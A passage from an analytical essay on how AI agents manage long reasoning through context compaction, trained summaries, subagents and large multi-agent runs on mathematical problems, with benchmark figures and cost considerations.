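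This evidence counts against the idea that a step can usually do without the thinking that came before it. It is weaker evidence against the carried-state version of the short-step assumption. In the games, the model mainly lost its understanding of the rules, which might have fitted into a paragraph, but the official program never prompted the model to write one. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so some of the drop in performance may have come from a situation the model had not met in training.

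### Compaction in coding agents

Even an agent that keeps its reasoning eventually fills its context. Compaction replaces the earlier context with a shorter version so the agent can continue. OpenAI uses compaction in ChatGPT and Codex and trains its models to work with it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes compaction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and leaves out repetitive tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

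*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes in much more detail how to train a model for this. The researchers worked with the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai, which uses their method to train its much larger GLM-5.2.

1. The agent works until it has fewer than 10,240 tokens of context left.
2. A fixed instruction asks the model to summarize the goal, the finished work, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps.
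3. The program starts a new context with the agent's standing instructions, the summary, and the last two rounds of tool use in full.
4. The agent continues, and can compact up to three times in one task.

The formula for the new context does not include the user's original request separately, only the summary's version of it, so an inaccurate summary could change the task. By contrast, Delethink and most of the summary methods tested on mathematics kept the question in every round.

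A summary can also omit a file path, an error message or a command that the agent has already tried without success. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the model that wrote the agent's summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent scored 49.0% with the worst of three summarizers, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best.

They then trained two models by reinforcement learning, with and without compaction. Each cell gives the score on SWE-bench Verified, then on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for an agent that types commands into a computer.

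| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training, one context | 47.3% / 14.6% | 57.8% / 18.0% |
| Before this training, with compaction | 50.5% / 13.5% | 59.8% / 21.3% |
| Trained and tested in one context | 52.5% / 16.9% | 58.3% / 20.2% |
| Trained in one context, tested with compaction | 48.2% / 12.4% | 62.5% / 23.6% |
| Trained with compaction, no reward for summaries | 54.5% / 12.4% | 64.5% / 21.7% |
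| Trained with compaction, summaries rewarded too | 56.0% / 20.2% | 66.4% / 26.2% |

Ordinary training improved the smaller model when it worked within a single context, but the model then did worse when the program compacted its history. A drop in accuracy after compaction can therefore come from the model's training, and doesn't by itself show that the work needs a long context.

In the most useful comparison, Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction, using a context of 160,000 tokens, twice the usual size, which they chose as enough to hold the full history. This model scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, while the model trained to compact scored 66.4% and 26.2%. The token budgets were not equal, since an agent that compacts three times can use up to 320,000 tokens in all. Still, with a similar kind of training, the agent with the shorter context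 did not perform worse.

Training across a compaction creates a problem of credit. Each stretch between compactions becomes a separate training example. If every example simply ends with the final reward, a summary from early in the task looks as if success followed it at once. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the credit for each stretch by

λ^N,

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches and λ is slightly below 1. If λ were 0.9999, a stretch with 10,000 tokens after it would keep about 37% of its credit. Without the correction, the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

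The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when the reward covered them, and shrank when it didn't. The trained agent also made fewer tool calls than before training, and Li and colleagues suggest that better summaries kept it from exploring the same code twice. So the best summary to carry forward in a programming task may be much longer than a supervisor would like to read.

Researchers still disagree about how to reward a summary. *AutoCompact* (2026) lets a coding agent choose when to compact its context, and rewards everything in a run, including the summaries, only if the finished code passes its tests. *RECAP* (2026) argues that a final reward gives only indirect feedback on compaction, and adds a signal for the effect of each compaction. Li and colleagues had decided against a separate reward because a hand-designed measure might miss details the agent would need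 later.

### Subagents with fresh contexts

An agent can also keep its context short by giving part of the work to a subagent. The main agent writes the instructions and gets back a report. If the subagent reads fifty web pages to find one date, the main agent's context grows by a sentence or two.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents at once. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. Much of that gain probably came from using more tokens. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic advised against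 the design when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said it suits most programming poorly.

In the same month Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In its example, two subagents build parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, the second produces a bird that doesn't match it, and the main agent has to combine the two. Each subagent made small style decisions that the instructions didn't cover. Cognition concluded that agents should share full histories, and recommended a single agent working in sequence. For tasks too long for one context, it suggested using a model to compress the history, so its objection to parallel subagents that can't see one another's choices doesn't extend to passing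 on a summary.

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic reported gains on questions that lead to many separate searches, while Cognition was mainly concerned with programs whose parts have to fit together.

Neither had trained a model to divide work, as Moonshot AI did for *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train a coordinating agent that can start up to 100 subagents, while keeping the subagents fixed. The coordinator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot at first gave it extra reward for working in parallel. On BrowseComp, a single agent scored 60.6%, a single agent that cleared its history when the history grew too long scored 74.9%, and the coordinator with subagents scored 78.4%. Clearing the history therefore achieved most of the gain without any subagents. Using subagents had a clearer advantage in speed,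 since Moonshot reported that it could finish up to 4.5 times sooner.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the idea to inputs that are too long for a model to read well at once. The program stores the input outside the model's context. The model writes code to search the input and cut it into pieces, then calls another model on the pieces it chooses. On a task that required comparing pairs of entries scattered through a long text, GPT-5 scored less than 0.1% when it read everything directly and 58% with this method. On short inputs, reading directly worked slightly better, as we would expect from Anchan and Sen's two taxes.

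Some jobs need hardly any discovery because they arrive as a list. Konrad's *How we built 58 numpy stubs in 40 hours* describes how one coordinating agent and 58 throwaway workers produced 58 pieces of numerical Python code in 12 waves over about 41 hours. Even here, two of Konrad's prompts changed the procedure partway through.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with the largest published run of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid, initially at rest, to infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people organised the work:

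- **By version of the question.** The official problem has four versions. Separate groups of agents received the versions that ask for a proof that the fluid stays smooth and those that ask for a proof that it need not.
- **By way of an easier problem.** OpenAI had also set its agents some related problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
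- **By approach.** OpenAI encouraged groups to try different methods. Agents could send messages only within their own group, so after some time OpenAI used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.

The group that found the solution had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a formal version of the proof.

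Most of these divisions are different attempts at the whole problem or a close relative of it, not components that someone later assembled. An agent looking for a singularity knew that this was its task, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The Euler problem comes closest to Ought's idea, since a worker could solve it without thinking about viscosity. But mathematicians already knew that the two problems were closely related, and OpenAI had picked the easier one before it knew how useful the answer would be.

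OpenAI did not publish how long each agent reasoned, but its totals allow a rough estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the average is

130,000,000,000 / 2,700,000 ≈ 48,000 tokens per message.

That is about 120 textbook pages of writing for every message, using Aghajohari and colleagues' estimate of page length. If 10,000 agents had shared the work equally throughout, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. These per-agent figures are much less certain, because other groups worked on the problem too, the number of agents changed during the run, and OpenAI switched to a newer version of its model partway through. The totals include code and tool calls as well as reasoning, and many agents could have done very little even if the averages are right.

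Still, these numbers would be hard to reconcile with a system of short steps. An agent that wrote close to 13 million tokens would almost certainly have had to shorten its context many times. The run is good evidence that many contexts, linked by messages and summaries, can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It counts against the view that the hardest thinking has to happen in one unbroken context, but it doesn't support the claim that workers can succeed with brief thinking and little knowledge.

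Smaller runs in mathematics have also given their agents ample time or tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks, after being prompted to use up to 64 agents in parallel. It was also instructed to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, summarize an August run in which an unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points of a function all lie on a single line. Claude raised the proven share of points on that line from about 42% to more than 66%. It started with more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens, or roughly half a million per subagent if the subagents did most of the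 writing.

OpenAI has not published a comparison with a smaller group of agents, so we can't tell whether the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made progress on it with a very different organisation. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the pair worked for about a year with Claude and Codex, and by mid-August had proved a similar result for the Euler equations with an outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November the two mathematicians announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's.

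### Price, speed and hardware

A company may choose a design because it is cheap or fast, even if another would be more accurate. Keeping a growing history costs less than its length suggests, because a provider can store the model's internal results for text it has already processed and reuse them as long as the beginning of the context stays the same. According to the documentation that bennetbo quotes, the Responses API improves this reuse by 40% to 80%. Compaction rewrites the context, so the model has to process the new version from scratch. That is a reason to compact rarely, whatever the best length for reasoning might be. Limited chip memory, however, is a reason to keep contexts shorter.

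The need for speed is a reason to divide work among agents. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax includes elapsed time in the rewards it uses to train its agents. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of the Millennium problems. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A company in a race may run 10,000 agents for four days even when a hundred would have found the same proof in a few months for less money.

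The public accounts also omit most of the evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI doesn't say how large its agents' contexts were or how the agents within a group divided the work, and it gives no example of what one agent asked another. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called on mathematicians to demand documentation of which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. The messages between agents would be especially informative, because they would show whether one agent could understand another's request without having followed the work behind it.
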